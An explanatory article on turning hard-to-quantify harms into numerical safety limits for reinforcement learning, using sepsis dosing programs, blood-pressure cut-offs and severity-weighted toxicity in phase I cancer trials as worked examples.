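# Setting numerical safety limits for harms that have no natural number

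## What a safety limit is, and why some harms resist numbers

A safety limit is a number that caps how much harm a system may cause while it pursues some other aim. Drug trials and chemical plants have such limits, and so does reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and shifts towards actions that score well. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviews programs that suggest fluids and blood-pressure drugs in intensive care, manage ventilators, and time messages to people with chronic illness. A doctor can act on the instruction "avoid needless suffering", but a learning program can't use it until somebody decides what counts as suffering and how much is too much.

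Four terms describe the problem. A *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation. The *reward* is the number that stands for benefit. The *cost* is a separate number, which the system records whenever something counted as harmful happens. The *limit* is how much cost the system may run up. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard way of putting these together, which in its simplest form reads:

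maximise *R*(π) over all available policies π, subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*

Here *R*(π) is the average total reward of policy π, *C*(π) is its average total cost, and *d* is the limit on that cost. If the cost is 1 for each patient who is harmed and 0 for everyone else, the average cost per patient is the share of patients who are harmed, and *d* = 0.05 means that at most 5 in 100 patients may be harmed.

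The formula requires a known cost and limit, but Liu and colleagues point out that in many real tasks nobody knows how to express the constraint mathematically. Their example is the safe distance between cars merging on a highway. This distance changes with speed, traffic and weather, and experienced drivers keep it without being able to write it down.

### Three numbers that people call "threshold"

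Suppose a program advises on drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital wants to be 95% sure that no more than 5% of patients will have a blood pressure below 55 mm Hg. People call each of these three numbers a threshold.

The 55 mm Hg is a *cut-off*, the value at which a measurement begins to count as a harmful event. The 5% is the limit. The 95% is the *confidence level*, which is how sure one must be, given finite data, that the system stays within the limit. In the literature, "threshold" can mean either the limit or the cut-off. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) uses it for the limit, while anaesthetists who study blood pressure mostly use it for the cut-off.

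The confidence level is the easiest part of a safety limit to forget. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, observes that freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely certain, so people have to state it with a degree of confidence. For example, a system with a true harm rate of 6% will harm three or fewer patients in a sample of 100 about one time in seven, and that result would make it seem well within a 5% limit.

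Changing any one of these numbers can also weaken the protection the others provide. Lowering the cut-off from 55 to 50 means fewer patients count as harmed, so the same 5% limit becomes easier to meet even though no patient is better off.

### How a harm can lack a number

Some harms, such as distress or loss of trust in a doctor, have no unit. Safety engineers traditionally defined harm as physical damage and, as Habli notes, added damage to psychological health only more recently. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* shows the usual workaround. Staff grade distress largely by what it leads to. A single clinic visit or a few disturbed days points to low harm, and a course of treatment longer than six months points to severe harm. Treatment can be measured in months, but its length reflects the health service's response as much as the patient's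 state, so somebody who suffers badly and never asks for help may be graded as low harm.

Other harms can only be ranked. The same guidance grades physical harm as none, low, moderate, severe or fatal, and defines the boundaries with some care. For example, a harm is severe if it requires more than two weeks of extra inpatient care. The guidance still describes the grades as judgements. A deep pressure ulcer that needs three months of extra care might be moderate, but the same ulcer on a heel is severe because it will probably impair walking even after it heals.

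People can count other harms separately but can't add them together, because the harms share no unit. A drug that prevents strokes may cause bleeding, and no set number of bleeds is equivalent to a stroke. NHS England grades physical and psychological harm on separate scales, but when an incident affects more than ten patients, it lets staff record only the patient with the most serious single harm of either kind. Staff must then decide whether a severe injury is worse than severe distress, without a conversion rate between the two scales.

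Low blood pressure during surgery has the opposite difficulty. Monitors measure it continuously in a good unit, but doctors don't agree where harm begins. *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction*, a literature review, reports a count of 140 definitions in 130 articles. The most common is a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) below 65 mm Hg. Others use the systolic pressure (the peak of each beat), with cut-offs of 100 or 80 mm Hg, or a fall of more than 20% from the patient's baseline, which requires deciding which reading is the baseline. *Higher vs. lower positive end-expiratory pressure during one-lung ventilation for thoracic surgery*, a meta-analysis from 2026, still had to use each trial's own definition, and added a second outcome based on whether the patient needed drugs to raise the pressure.

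Low blood pressure can appear rare or nearly universal in the same group of patients, depending on how it is defined, so a 5% limit may be lax under one cut-off and impossible to meet under another. Maleczek, Laxar and colleagues (2024), in *Definition of clinically relevant intraoperative hypotension*, used surgical records to look for the definitions that best fitted death within 30 days and length of stay. That is a sensible way to narrow the options, but someone still has to decide which of those outcomes the cut-off should serve.

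### Why ranks do not add up

If we numbered the grades (none 0, low 1, moderate 2, severe 3, fatal 4) and let the program add them, four low harms would equal one death.

The error is easiest to see where researchers have measured the distances between ranks. Stroke trials commonly use the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). *A systematic review and meta-analysis of health utility values* pooled four studies that had put a value on each state, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. The pooled value was 0.91 at rank 0 and 0.85 at rank 1, then fell to 0.73 at rank 2, 0.54 at rank 3, 0.26 at rank 4 and −0.04 at rank 5. The step from rank 0 to rank 1 loses 0.06, and the step from 4 to 5 loses 0.30. Summing the ranks counts five patients slipping from 0 to 1 as five units of harm and one patient slipping from 4 to 5 as one, though the two losses are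 equal by the pooled values. A program that minimised the sum of ranks would therefore let the one patient slip from 4 to 5 to keep the other five at 0.

These values are uncertain because the four studies differed a good deal. Their estimates for rank 5 ranged from −0.17 to 0.11. The order of the ranks is also open to dispute. *Health Utility Weighting of the Modified Rankin Scale* notes that some people would rather die than live bedridden and completely dependent, which would make rank 6 (death) preferable to rank 5.

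This problem is not unique to stroke. According to Horton and Tennant (2011), in *Patient Reported Outcomes*, ranked scales do not support averages or change scores, and it is far from certain that summing several ranked items even preserves the order. *Describing variability of intensively collected longitudinal ordinal data with latent spline models* points out that pain scores are also hard to compare between people, since one patient's 3 may be another's 2 or 4.

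We can still count ranked harms. For example, we can calculate the share of patients whose harm is severe or worse without knowing how much worse each grade is than the one below it. But a death and a three-week hospital stay count the same in this measure.

### Three policies and a limit of 5%

A small invented example shows what a limit does once the counting is settled. A hospital can choose among three policies:

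| Policy | Benefit per patient | Patients who come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6% |
| B | 8 | 3% |
| C | 5 | 1% |

The limit is 5%. Policy A breaks it, so the best single policy is B, with a benefit of 8. But B leaves two percentage points of the allowance unused. If the hospital treats two thirds of patients under A and one third under B, chosen at random, harm averages exactly 5% and benefit averages 9.33. (A patient who lands in the A group still faces a 6% risk, because this limit binds the average and not the single patient.)

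Mixing also arises in problems other than this example. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. The robot can do this by choosing at random between the permitted moves.

The example also shows how much benefit the hospital gives up for each percentage point of harm it removes. Between 6% and 3%, it gives up 2 units of benefit to remove 3 points, or 0.67 per point. Between 3% and 1%, it gives up 3 units to remove 2 points, or 1.5 per point. The *multiplier* is this rate at the limit in force. At 5% it is 0.67, so tightening the limit to 4% lowers the best attainable benefit from 9.33 to 8.67. At 2% it is 1.5. At 7% it is zero, because A already meets the limit and a slightly tighter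 one would not reduce the benefit.

A learning program has to find these trade-off rates itself. Usually, it maximises *R*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*), where λ is the multiplier, and raises λ while harm exceeds the limit and lowers it while harm is below. Suppose λ starts at zero and changes each round by a tenth of the gap between harm and the limit, in percentage points. The program picks A, overshoots by one point, and λ rises by 0.1. After seven such rounds λ is 0.7, above the trade-off rate of 0.67, so B becomes the better choice. B undershoots by two points, so λ drops to 0.5, and from then on the program repeats A, A, B. Two thirds of the rounds go to A, which is the right mixture.

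Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a program that keeps adjusting in this way meets the limit in the long run and comes close to the best possible benefit. Their proof does not cover the policy in use when the process stops. In this example, stopping would leave the hospital with either A alone or B alone.

The proof also assumes that some policy can keep the limit with room to spare. A limit is *feasible* if at least one available policy can keep it. Here no limit below 1% is feasible, since C is the safest policy there is. Set the limit at 0.5% and even C overshoots in every round, so λ climbs forever. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend watching for exactly this, because a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no solution satisfies the constraint. The remedy then is a safer policy or a different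 limit, and more training will supply neither if the options stay the same. (Withholding treatment might look like a fourth policy with no harm at all, but untreated patients come to harm too.)

### A fixed penalty or a limit

In a simpler and very common approach, the designer picks a penalty for each unit of cost, subtracts it from the reward and trains the program on the result. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two approaches use the same calculation, except that with a fixed penalty the multiplier never changes.

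In the hospital, a penalty below 0.67 per percentage point selects A, one between 0.67 and 1.5 selects B, and a higher one selects C, so harm jumps from 6% to 3% to 1% as the penalty rises. At exactly 0.67, A, B and every mixture of them tie, so the penalty can't identify the mixture that meets the limit. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the hope of finding one correct weight the "scalarization fallacy", because a problem with a single combined reward always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, while some problems with limits have no such policy.

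Even when mixtures are ruled out, a penalty can fail to select the best policy under a limit. Suppose B's benefit were 6.5 instead of 8. B would still be the best single policy under the 5% limit, but no penalty would select it, because A scores highest when the penalty is below 1 and C scores highest when it is above 1. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same point for a smooth curve.

The practical objection is that nobody knows how much harm will remain under a given penalty. Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque under 25%. A penalty of 0.1 left a swimming robot at 32.8%, well over the limit. The same penalty brought a running robot down to 13.9%, but its reward fell to just below zero, compared with nearly 3,000 without a penalty. With a penalty that adjusted itself, the two robots ended much closer to the limit, at 24% and 26.7%, though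 the second still exceeded it.

Ramirez and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a classification task with a required level of 70%. They tried 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a moving multiplier, 15 hit it. They concede that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked.

Their other argument, which may matter more for medicine, is about accountability. An outsider can check whether a system meets a limit of "no more than 5%", and anyone who relaxes it to 7% does so openly, whereas lowering a penalty looks like tuning software. Zhao adds that designers should not express absolute clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because a program can violate them in exchange for enough benefit elsewhere.

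There is still a case for penalties. Ramirez and colleagues grant that a penalty may suit a quantity with no clear threshold, where a hard constraint would draw a sharper line than the problem warrants. Many of the harms above fit that description. A limit also doesn't reward the program for reducing harm below the limit. Under the 5% rule, the hospital uses its whole allowance, whereas a penalty of 0.7 would have selected B, which reduces harm to 3% but gives up 1.33 units of benefit.

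So the choice between a limit and a penalty depends largely on what people can defend. If they can defend a specific level ("we would not run this ward with more than 5 in 100 harmed"), a limit states it directly. If they can only say that less harm is better, a penalty reflects their view more accurately, provided that they measure and publish the resulting harm. Both methods trade benefit against harm. A committee that settles on 5% in this example is making that trade at a rate of 0.67 per percentage point, even if it never calculated the rate, so it would do well to check whether it finds that rate acceptable.

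### The steps of the task

Anyone who has to set such a limit, or judge one, works through these steps:

1. Name an event that the system can count.
2. Weigh unlike harms, if one limit must cover several.
3. Establish who may decide, and obtain their judgement.
4. Choose the number.
5. Train the system to keep the limit, and check that it does.
6. Test how results change at other values.
7. Watch in use for signs that the limit is too loose or too tight.

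## From a feared harm to an event the system can count

To turn a feared harm into something countable, people first identify a *hazard*, a situation that can lead to harm if nobody controls it. They then write a requirement that the system must meet to control the hazard. Finally, they choose a *proxy event*, a measurable event that stands in for the harm, and a cut-off for deciding whether the event has happened.

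Two studies from 2021 and 2022 of programs that recommend sepsis treatment show in detail how a feared harm becomes an event the system can count. Sepsis can lower a patient's blood pressure until the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They monitor the mean arterial pressure and grade organ damage with the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), where a higher total means worse organ failure. Nobody knows the best doses for a given patient, so researchers tried reinforcement learning.

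### Finding the hazard

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, started with the ward and turned to the program later. In their planned workflow, a doctor writes down a dose, sees the program's recommendation, and then makes the final decision, which a nurse carries out. Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant went through this workflow using the guidewords omission, commission (doing something nobody intended), early, late and incorrect. The technique derives from HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Studies), which the chemical industry uses to identify what could go wrong with flows through a plant.

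For vasopressors, "omission" suggests a patient who gets no drug, and "late" suggests a delay. "Incorrect" led the team to three hazards: the wrong drug, the wrong dose, and a sudden change in dose. They skipped "early" because researchers were still studying whether giving vasopressors earlier helps.

The team then focused on sudden changes in dose. Noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a new dose acts fast. A sharp drop in dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause very high pressure or an irregular heartbeat. This hazard is easy to miss if we judge recommendations one at a time, because the doses before and after the change may each look reasonable on their own.

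The team worked backwards from a sudden change at the bedside and listed 19 possible causes. They included a kinked line, a nurse's arithmetic error, and a doctor accepting a bad recommendation because it came from a computer. Only five, such as missing inputs or a poorly chosen training objective, lay in the program's design, so a limit on what the program recommends controls only part of the hazard. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* likewise treats a clinical pathway as a combination of technology, staff and information, and asks developers to identify the full range of hazards in it.

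For the program itself, Jia and colleagues wrote the requirement "Sudden changes in recommended dose shall be close to clinician practice." Five more detailed requirements covered the inputs, the reward, the training objective, the tuning and the choice of patients. Clinicians are a sensible comparison group, but the main requirement doesn't define what counts as sudden or how close is close enough.

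### Where 0.75 came from

Jia and colleagues counted a change as sudden if the dose moved by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min) in one step. They note that doctors usually regard doses above 0.5 as high and rarely go above 1.0, so a jump of this size looks dangerous. The exact number, though, follows from the way the program handles doses. It chooses among five vasopressor levels, each of which covers a range:

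| Level | Range (mcg/kg/min) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.002 to 0.079 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08 to 0.2 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.201 to 0.449 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 1.005 | 0.786 |

The dose changes by 0.786 between the medians of levels 0 and 4, which is above the cut-off, and by 0.746 between those of levels 1 and 4, which is just below it. In practice, the proxy event is therefore a jump between no drug and the highest level, in either direction. A cut-off of 0.76 or 0.78 would pick out the same jumps, while 0.74 would also include those between levels 1 and 4.

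The levels also don't reliably reflect the size of the real change. If we use the medians in place of actual doses, a patient who goes from 0 to 0.46 counts as making a sudden jump, while one who goes from 0.07 to 1.0 does not, although the second change is twice as large.

The cut-off is a sensible way to catch the most extreme jump in dose the program can recommend. It is less well supported as a claim about where harm begins, because the figures Jia and colleagues cite for it describe high doses, not large changes in dose. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, used 0.75 as the cut-off for both the dose and the change in dose. The research they cited links 0.75 to higher mortality, but as a threshold for the dose, so it supports the cut-off for the dose better than the cut-off for the change.

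When Fang and colleagues raised the cut-off for a sudden change from 0.75 to 0.9, the rate in doctors' records fell from 2.45% to 1.88%, and the rate for an earlier learned policy fell from 21.00% to 20.62%. The policy looks far more erratic than the doctors at either cut-off, so that comparison doesn't depend on choosing 0.75.

### Is 8% close to 3%?

Jia and colleagues counted how many of 2,160 test patients had at least one sudden jump. In the doctors' records, 60 patients (3%) did. The original program, which they adapted from one that other researchers published in 2017, would have recommended a jump for 756 (35%).

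One reason is that the program had no input for how much the dose had changed since the previous step. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a paper on a simulated test environment for such programs, warns that choosing the best action from the current state alone can lead to many sudden changes.

The team made two alterations. They added the change in dose since the previous step to the program's inputs. They also added a term to the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

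λ₂ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty term is zero until the change exceeds 0.75 and then grows with the excess. For a jump between the medians of levels 0 and 4, the excess is only 0.036, so the effect depends heavily on λ₂, a weight that the designers set by hand. Because this weight is fixed, the penalty doesn't cap how many jumps remain.

The modified program recommended a jump for 170 patients, or 8%, and Jia and colleagues concluded that it met the requirement. That conclusion depends on how far the program may exceed the doctors' rate. The alterations cut the excess from 696 patients to 110, a reduction of 84%, but the modified program would still make the jump in nearly three times as many patients as the doctors did. It would have failed a limit of twice the doctors' rate. Under a limit of 5 percentage points above the doctors' rate, the result would have depended on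 rounding, because the unrounded difference is 5.09 points.

Any of these rules might be reasonable, but somebody has to pick one before seeing the result. Jia and colleagues used the counts as evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. A regulator who reads that argument has to accept "close" without a definition or supply one.

Matching the doctors' rate of sudden changes may also be the wrong target. Some of the 60 patients may have deteriorated so fast that they needed a high dose at once, and others may have had their dose changed by mistake. Fang and colleagues report that their method reduced sudden changes to zero, but we can't tell from that count whether some patients who needed a rapid increase would have gone without it.

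### Requirements with numbers in them

The University of York, where most of Jia's team worked, also developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case step by step. Developers set the scope, write safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. At each stage they collect evidence and write the argument it supports. If a check fails, they return to an earlier stage.

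In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to programs that learn by acting. One can usually say whether a single output from an image classifier is right, but when a program acts repeatedly, it is hard to call one action in one situation safe or unsafe. They therefore recommend analysing sequences of steps. The dose jump is an example, because identifying one requires comparing two doses. They also replace the usual fixed data sets with plans for training and testing, because such a program generates much of its data as it runs.

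Their worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe zones. A hazard analysis concluded that a total of about 20 time steps in the zones could put the cargo at substantial risk. The resulting requirements include the numbers that Jia's lacked. The vehicle must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.6, and it must not spend more than 20 steps in an unsafe zone. A third requirement attaches a probability of 0.1 to collisions.

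Even these requirements are worded ambiguously, which makes their numbers less useful. The hazard analysis added up the time across all zones, but the requirement refers to "an unsafe zone", so a vehicle that spends 15 steps in each of two zones might pass. The requirement also gives no probability, so read literally, one breach in a million missions would violate it. The collision requirement, read literally, is that the vehicle should *avoid* the obstacle with a probability of 0.1, though Imrie and colleagues presumably mean that the chance of a collision should not exceed 0.1.

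### Four dangerous decisions

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a sepsis program that researchers at Imperial College London published in 2018. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how it works. The Imperial researchers trained it on data from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care admissions in Boston. The program splits each patient's record into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 patient states, and suggests doses of fluid and noradrenaline.

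Two members of the team recount in University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) that the hazard Jia identified was the absence of any hard rule against obviously dangerous decisions. The team's clinicians then described decisions that give far too little or far too much of either treatment. Pressures are in mm Hg:

| Scenario | Patient | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|---|
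| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 mcg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| D | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

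Festor and colleagues use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, to judge whether a patient is short of fluid. They admit that it is a poor proxy but say it was the best available in their data.

They also say that no clear cut-off exists for low or high blood pressure, so they repeated the comparison over a range of pressures. In scenarios A, B and D, the AI Clinician consistently made fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors. In scenario C, which is very rare, the difference was not statistically significant. The test treats decisions as independent although many come from the same patient, so it probably overstates the certainty. Because the team tested a range and not only 55, a reader who prefers a different cut-off within that range can still accept the comparison.

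The 53.7% figure is more awkward, because if scenario A really describes an obviously dangerous decision, doctors in major teaching hospitals made it more than half the time they had the chance. Festor and colleagues found that these patients had lower SOFA scores and lower lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen), so doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some of the patients were probably close to death and no longer receiving full treatment, although the team had tried to exclude such patients. Scenario B also has legitimate exceptions, since doctors may deliberately raise blood pressure after certain brain haemorrhages.

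About seven in ten of the doctors' unsafe decisions come from Scenario A, so doubts about that scenario also apply to the total. The comparison between the program and the doctors is still informative, but it would be hard to justify calling every one of those decisions an error.

### What a 30-point penalty changed

Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision. They found by trial and error that 30 points was enough to change the program's recommendations, so the number doesn't measure how bad the harm is. The penalty is also the same for all four scenarios, though nobody argued that the four harms are equal.

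The doctors made one of the four unsafe decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, or 2.2%. The original program would have made one at 20,079, and the retrained program at 18,929, or 1.9%. Festor and colleagues emphasise the 12% reduction from the doctors to the retrained program, but more than half of that reduction was present before the retraining. The penalty removed 1,150 unsafe decisions, about 6% of those the original program would have made.

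They also estimated the *value* of each policy, which is the average total reward it would earn. The median estimate was 99.5 for the original program, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. The 9.5-point gap between the two programs does not show how much survival was lost to the extra safety, because only the retrained program's estimate includes the new penalties. If the retrained program saved exactly as many patients as the original and still made one penalised decision for every three patients, the penalties alone would lower its value by about 10 points (ignoring any discount for later rewards). The same drop could also come from fewer penalties combined with a real loss of survival.

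Festor and colleagues point out that we should expect a lower value under a harsher reward, but they conclude that the usual trade-off between performance and safety is "not really apparent". Their figures don't establish this. A fair test would score both policies with the original reward and report the unsafe decisions separately.

Another difficulty is that the estimates come from patients treated by doctors, never by the program. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, warns that these methods assume the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which is rarely true. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) found in preliminary experiments that adding information about doctors' actions did not significantly improve predictions of how sepsis severity would change. If the records show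 so little about the effect of a different dose, we should be cautious about any estimate of how a new dosing policy would perform.

### Tests with doctors, and at the bedside

Researchers from the same group later tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice from a program of this kind. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a bedside chart and a screen of recommendations. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of taking them from the AI Clinician and, as in 2022, defined the unsafe ones by extreme under- or overdosing. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those they referred to a senior colleague.

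This is useful evidence about the cause that Jia's team had listed, a doctor who goes along with a bad recommendation. It may be optimistic, because extreme doses are easy to spot, as the researchers acknowledge. It also tests the labels. The doctors would have stopped 29% of the recommendations that the researchers had labelled safe, so doctors clearly mean more by safe treatment than avoiding the listed dangers. A smaller check had gone better. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* used the same kind of simulation and reports that doctors who piloted the six cases agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings.

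Evidence from real wards is much thinner. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for running the AI Clinician itself on live data in four intensive care units, to confirm that the software works reliably. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial registration, describes a follow-up study that would show the recommendations on bedside computers and record whether doctors agreed with a dose and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically. Another copy of the registration, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists a planned completion date of June 2023, a last update in February 2023, and a status of "unknown". Neither study appears to have published results, and neither was designed to measure whether fewer unsafe decisions lead to fewer harmed patients.

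### Checking a proxy event

Asking independent doctors whether they agree with the labels is a good first check, and the pilot above shows that it needn't cost much. It works best if the doctors see the whole case, because the exceptions in scenarios A and B show up only in the patient's history.

It also helps to look for trivial ways to avoid the event. A program can avoid scenario A by giving 21 mL of fluid an hour, or a trace of vasopressor, to a patient whose pressure is 50. The retrained AI Clinician did recommend more low-dose vasopressors. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting untreated low pressure, which may be right, but a token dose would lower the count just as well. A program can also avoid Jia's sudden jump by going from level 0 to level 1 and then to level 4. Counting patients whose pressure is still low in the next block would help to expose the first problem,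 and counting dose changes over two steps would help to expose the second.

Some ways of avoiding an event create the opposite harm. If we penalise only sudden increases, the program may respond too slowly to a patient who is getting worse, and "delay" was on Jia's original list of hazards. Festor's scenarios are better here because they cover both too little and too much treatment.

The program must also have inputs that let it detect the event. Jia's team discovered this when they had to add the change in dose as an input. A lack of such inputs may also explain why the 30-point penalty achieved so little. If one of the AI Clinician's 750 states includes patients with a pressure of 52 and patients with a pressure of 58, and they all get the same recommendation, no penalty can make the program treat the two groups differently.

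An event's rate can also differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated per patient or per decision. Jia and colleagues counted patients with at least one jump, so a patient with ten jumps counts the same as a patient with one. Festor and colleagues counted decisions. If each patient had 20 decisions and each decision had an independent 2.2% chance of being unsafe, 36% of patients would have at least one unsafe decision. Real unsafe decisions probably cluster in the same patients, which would lower that share, but a 5% limit would still mean something quite different under the two methods.

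Finally, the conclusion should hold under a reasonable change in the cut-off, which is a demanding test when experts disagree widely. Two studies use lactate as a safety measure. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts assigning cost at 2.0 mmol/L, whereas *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets its cut-off at 8.5.

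One way to depend less on a single cut-off is to let the cost rise gradually. The benchmark does this for high blood pressure in a group of patients other than its sepsis group:

cost = min(2, max(0, (mean arterial pressure − 85) / 10))

A pressure of 86 scores 0.1, 95 scores 1, and 105 or more scores 2. A patient who drifts slightly over 85 adds very little, whereas under a yes-or-no rule they would count as a full event. But somebody still has to choose the starting point, the slope and the maximum. The total is also harder to explain to a hospital committee than a share of patients, especially as the benchmark adds this score to three others, for high lactate, low urine output and low blood oxygen, and treats a point of each as equally bad.

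## Weighing unlike harms on one scale

Cancer drugs cause several side effects at once, so researchers testing them must decide how to combine nausea, liver damage and low blood counts. They usually reduce these to a single yes-or-no event. Some researchers instead weight each side effect and add up the weights, and some machine-learning programs now do much the same with blood pressure and lactate.

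Researchers run a phase I trial to find the highest dose of a treatment that patients can tolerate. Staff grade each side effect, or *toxicity*, on a common scale. *Longitudinal Collection of Patient-Reported Outcomes and Activity Data during CAR-T Therapy* summarises the grades: 0 is absent, 1 mild, 2 moderate, 3 severe, 4 life-threatening and 5 death. The trial protocol defines a *dose-limiting toxicity*, a side effect too severe to accept often, and most protocols set the threshold at grade 3.

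Once a trial has defined which toxicities are dose-limiting, only the number of patients who have one matters. *A phase I/II study of gemcitabine during radiotherapy in children* used the traditional rule. Doctors treat three patients at a dose, and if one of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, they treat three more. If more than one of the six has such a toxicity, they do not raise the dose further.

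### What the yes-or-no event discards

This rule is easy to follow, but it treats very different harms as equal. In *NCCAM/NCI Phase 1 Study of Mistletoe Extract and Gemcitabine*, three patients at the highest dose had a dose-limiting toxicity. One had a skin infection at the injection site, one had acute kidney failure, and one had a dangerously low white blood cell count. These three events were enough to set the maximum at the next lower dose, and the skin infection counted as much as the kidney failure.

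The rule also ignores toxicities below the cutoff. Bekele and Thall (2004), in *Dose-Finding Based on Multiple Toxicities in a Soft Tissue Sarcoma Trial*, point out that if several patients have a grade 2 toxicity, a conventional trial raises the dose as if they had none, although grade 2 at one dose is a warning of grade 3 at the next. Lower grades can also matter in their own right. According to *Challenges and Innovations in Phase I Dose-Finding Designs for Molecularly Targeted Agents*, patients who have several lower-grade toxicities at once may drop out.

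Bekele and Thall also compare two invented sets of results, each with 30% of patients at grade 3 or 4. In one, half the patients have no side effects and 10% reach grade 4. In the other, only 10% have no side effects, half have grade 2, and 20% reach grade 4. Few patients would be indifferent between the two, but both give the same count of dose-limiting toxicities.

### Giving each harm a weight

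Bekele and Thall were designing a trial combining gemcitabine, a chemotherapy drug, with radiation before surgery for soft tissue sarcoma. They worked with three oncologists who would run the trial. There were ten possible doses of gemcitabine, from 100 to 1,000 milligrams per square metre of body surface (mg/m²).

Their first design was conventional. It combined five yes-or-no toxicities into one event and aimed for a target toxicity level of 30%. When they presented it, the discussion turned to low blood counts, which are much more serious in a patient who also has a fever. The team started again and asked the oncologists for a *severity weight*, a number for each grade of each toxicity:

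| Toxicity | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood counts without fever | – | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Low blood counts with fever | – | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Dermatitis | – | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Liver toxicity | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Nausea or vomiting | – | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Fatigue | – | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The oncologists could go up to 10 but never went above 6. This makes no difference, because only the ratios between the weights matter.

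A patient's *total toxicity burden* is the sum of the weights assigned to their toxicities. The first patient in the trial had grade 3 low blood counts without fever, grade 3 dermatitis and grade 3 nausea, so their burden was 1.0 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5.0.

Adding weights assumes that two harms together are as bad as the sum of the two apart. That assumption fails when low blood counts occur with fever, so the team gave the combination its own category and weights. Anyone who adds up weighted harms can do the same, as long as there are only a few such combinations.

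The oncologists had also asked for early warnings to count, and the table does this less well. It starts at grade 3 for everything except liver toxicity, so grade 2 dermatitis adds nothing to the burden, just as it adds nothing to a conventional count.

### Eliciting a target burden

The weights don't determine how much burden is acceptable, and few doctors would have an opinion on whether a burden of 3 is too high. Bekele and Thall therefore used a decision that oncologists already make. They described the side effects in 16 imaginary groups of four patients and asked the oncologists, for each group, whether they would raise, repeat or lower the dose.

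They then ordered the groups by average burden. All the "raise" answers had to come first, then all the "repeat" answers, then all the "lower" answers. If the answers broke this order, the team and the oncologists revised the weights, the cases or the decisions and tried again. In the final version, the oncologists would raise the dose at every burden up to 2.38, repeat it at 3.00, 3.00 and 3.12, and lower it from 4.00 upwards. The target is the average of the three "repeat" values, 3.04.

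Two decimal places make this look more exact than it is. The oncologists saw no case between 2.38 and 3.00 or between 3.12 and 4.00, so we don't know where in those gaps they would have changed their minds. Still, the target is based on 16 concrete judgements, and most limits are based on far fewer.

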